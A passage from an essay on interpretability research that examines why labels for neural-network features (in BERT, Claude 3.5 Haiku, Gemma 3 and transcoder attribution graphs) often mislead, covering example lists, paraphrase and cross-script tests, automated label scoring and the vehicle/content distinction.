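They also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to other images. Suppose a unit gives 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one. Its activation may rise in proportion to brightness, or it may stay at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.95 and then rise sharply. The extreme images are the same in both cases, but a light grey of 0.9 gives 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second. The proof covers the worst case for neural networks, including trained ones. It rules out a guarantee but does not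 show that trained units usually jump like the second one. Researchers can also test a unit on images between the extremes, such as the grey one.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at real examples too. Real examples are not completely reliable either. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presented ways to alter a network that change the pictures and the real examples at once, and even whole circuits.

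### Lists of text passages

A word can't be changed by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, so researchers who study language models rarely generate their examples this way. Their "feature visualisations" are usually lists of passages from a large collection of text, with the words where the feature is active highlighted. Ameisen and colleagues begin their lists with the strongest activations and include weaker ones down to zero. They also list the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely.

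These passages are real text, but which ones appear depends on the collection searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list on its own suggests a clear label. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

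They also made lists for random directions in BERT's activity, which nobody had reason to think meaningful. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons and 27 of 33 lists for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. A striking pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything. Patterns appear even for random directions partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike. The features in attribution graphs come from a different method, and their patterns may be better evidence, but random directions would be a useful comparison for them too.

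When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they found that they had often misread such lists. For example, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for "sum ends in 5." They also had trouble telling apart features for rough size at different scales, and couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the text. They corrected these mistakes using the plots over all the sums.

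Labels for features of ordinary language are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature accurately labeled "say 'during'" should be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even narrower.

A label can also fit what a feature does on one prompt but be wrong in general. One feature grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. It was included because of what it did on that prompt, which is a fair reason, but a reader of the diagram would not guess that the box contains such a feature.

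### Does the label predict anything?

The simplest test of a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match the label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label fit the examples that had activated the feature, but it was almost useless for predicting which other texts would.

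Another way to test a feature's label is to change a text's words but keep its meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) did this with a feature that seemed to represent reasoning because it was active while a model worked through problems, for instance subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. The feature did not respond to paraphrases of the original passages, but it responded as strongly as it had to the originals when given plain descriptions of objects that used words such as "cube" and "rectangle". The paper concludes that the feature tracks vocabulary.

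Serbian suits this test particularly well because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and can convert between them letter by letter. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features of the model Gemma 3 27B that had labels about content and were active on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence. In a late layer, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except the Cyrillic Serbian one.

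The low figure for English results partly from how Karne chose the features, but this can't explain the gap between the two alphabets. Karne adds that a related feature may respond in place of the missing one. If so, a graph for a Serbian prompt could lack "Olympic athletes" even though the model had detected the topic.

With millions of features, researchers need to automate labelling and testing. Usually one language model writes the label and another scores it, for example by using the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word and comparing the prediction with the real activity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing parts of the procedure. In a small model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in this score, and the design of the sparse dictionary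 for less than 7%. The ten features that scored best with one sample were hardly more likely than randomly chosen features to score best with another. Rewording the labels had much less effect. Average scores were fairly stable, but a reader can't use them to check whether a particular box has the right label.

Existing labels are also an unreliable standard for judging new ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and examined cases where their answers disagreed with the automatic labels. Poor automatic labels caused 43.5% of these disagreements, and clear mistakes by the trained models caused 27%.

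A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a whole state of the network's activity instead of a single feature. One copy of the model turns the activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. A good reconstruction shows that the text distinguishes this activity from others, but not that the text is true, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same distinction.

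### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as the lines on a map or the firing of a nerve cell. The content is what is represented, such as the coastline or an approaching predator. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, points out that the word "feature" blurs this distinction. For example, Olah and colleagues describe features as parts of the network that weights connect, but also write of the network looking for eyes and whiskers, which are in the image.

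In an attribution graph, the vehicle is a unit with a measured activation, and the content is what the label is meant to describe. Claims about the vehicle and claims about the content need different evidence. If removing a feature changes the output, the vehicle matters, but this does not show what its content is. The same was true of the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities.

According to the essay, a creature represents those aspects of its surroundings that it both tracks and uses to guide its behaviour. To apply this to a feature in a network, researchers need evidence of which inputs activate the feature and what the network does with its activity. For the "6 plus 9" feature, the plots over all the sums provide the first kind of evidence, and the experiment with journal years provides the second.

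The difference between what activates a feature and what it promotes also helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled this feature at first. They report that it directly promotes answers ending in 5, so "sum ends in 5" was a fair description of its effect but a wrong description of what activates it. Many labels in published graphs describe only a feature's cause or only its effect. "Texas" suggests a cause and "say a capital" suggests an effect, and readers can easily guess the other wrongly.

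### Labels and line types

Feynman diagrams have no comparable problem with labels. The rules determine what each type of line contributes to the formula, so the wavy line in the muon diagram always stands for the photon factor. Someone who mistakenly treated it as a Z boson would get a different cross-section. But researchers calculate the arrows in an attribution graph without using the labels, so renaming the "Texas" node "cowboys" would change none of the numbers. A wrong label therefore causes no error in the calculation that could reveal it.

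Experiments also helped fix the line types. Physicists had to discover the Z boson and measure its mass, but the result then applied to every diagram with a Z boson line. Researchers have to investigate each feature separately, and a transcoder can have millions of them. Their findings about a feature may hold only for the kinds of text they tried.

Features have a better claim to be real than photon lines do. The rule for the photon line is exact, but physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the collision corresponds to the line. When a node in a circuit diagram is one of the network's own neurons, its activity certainly exists, and only its meaning is in doubt. A transcoder feature falls in between, because its activation is a number in the replacement model rather than in the original network.
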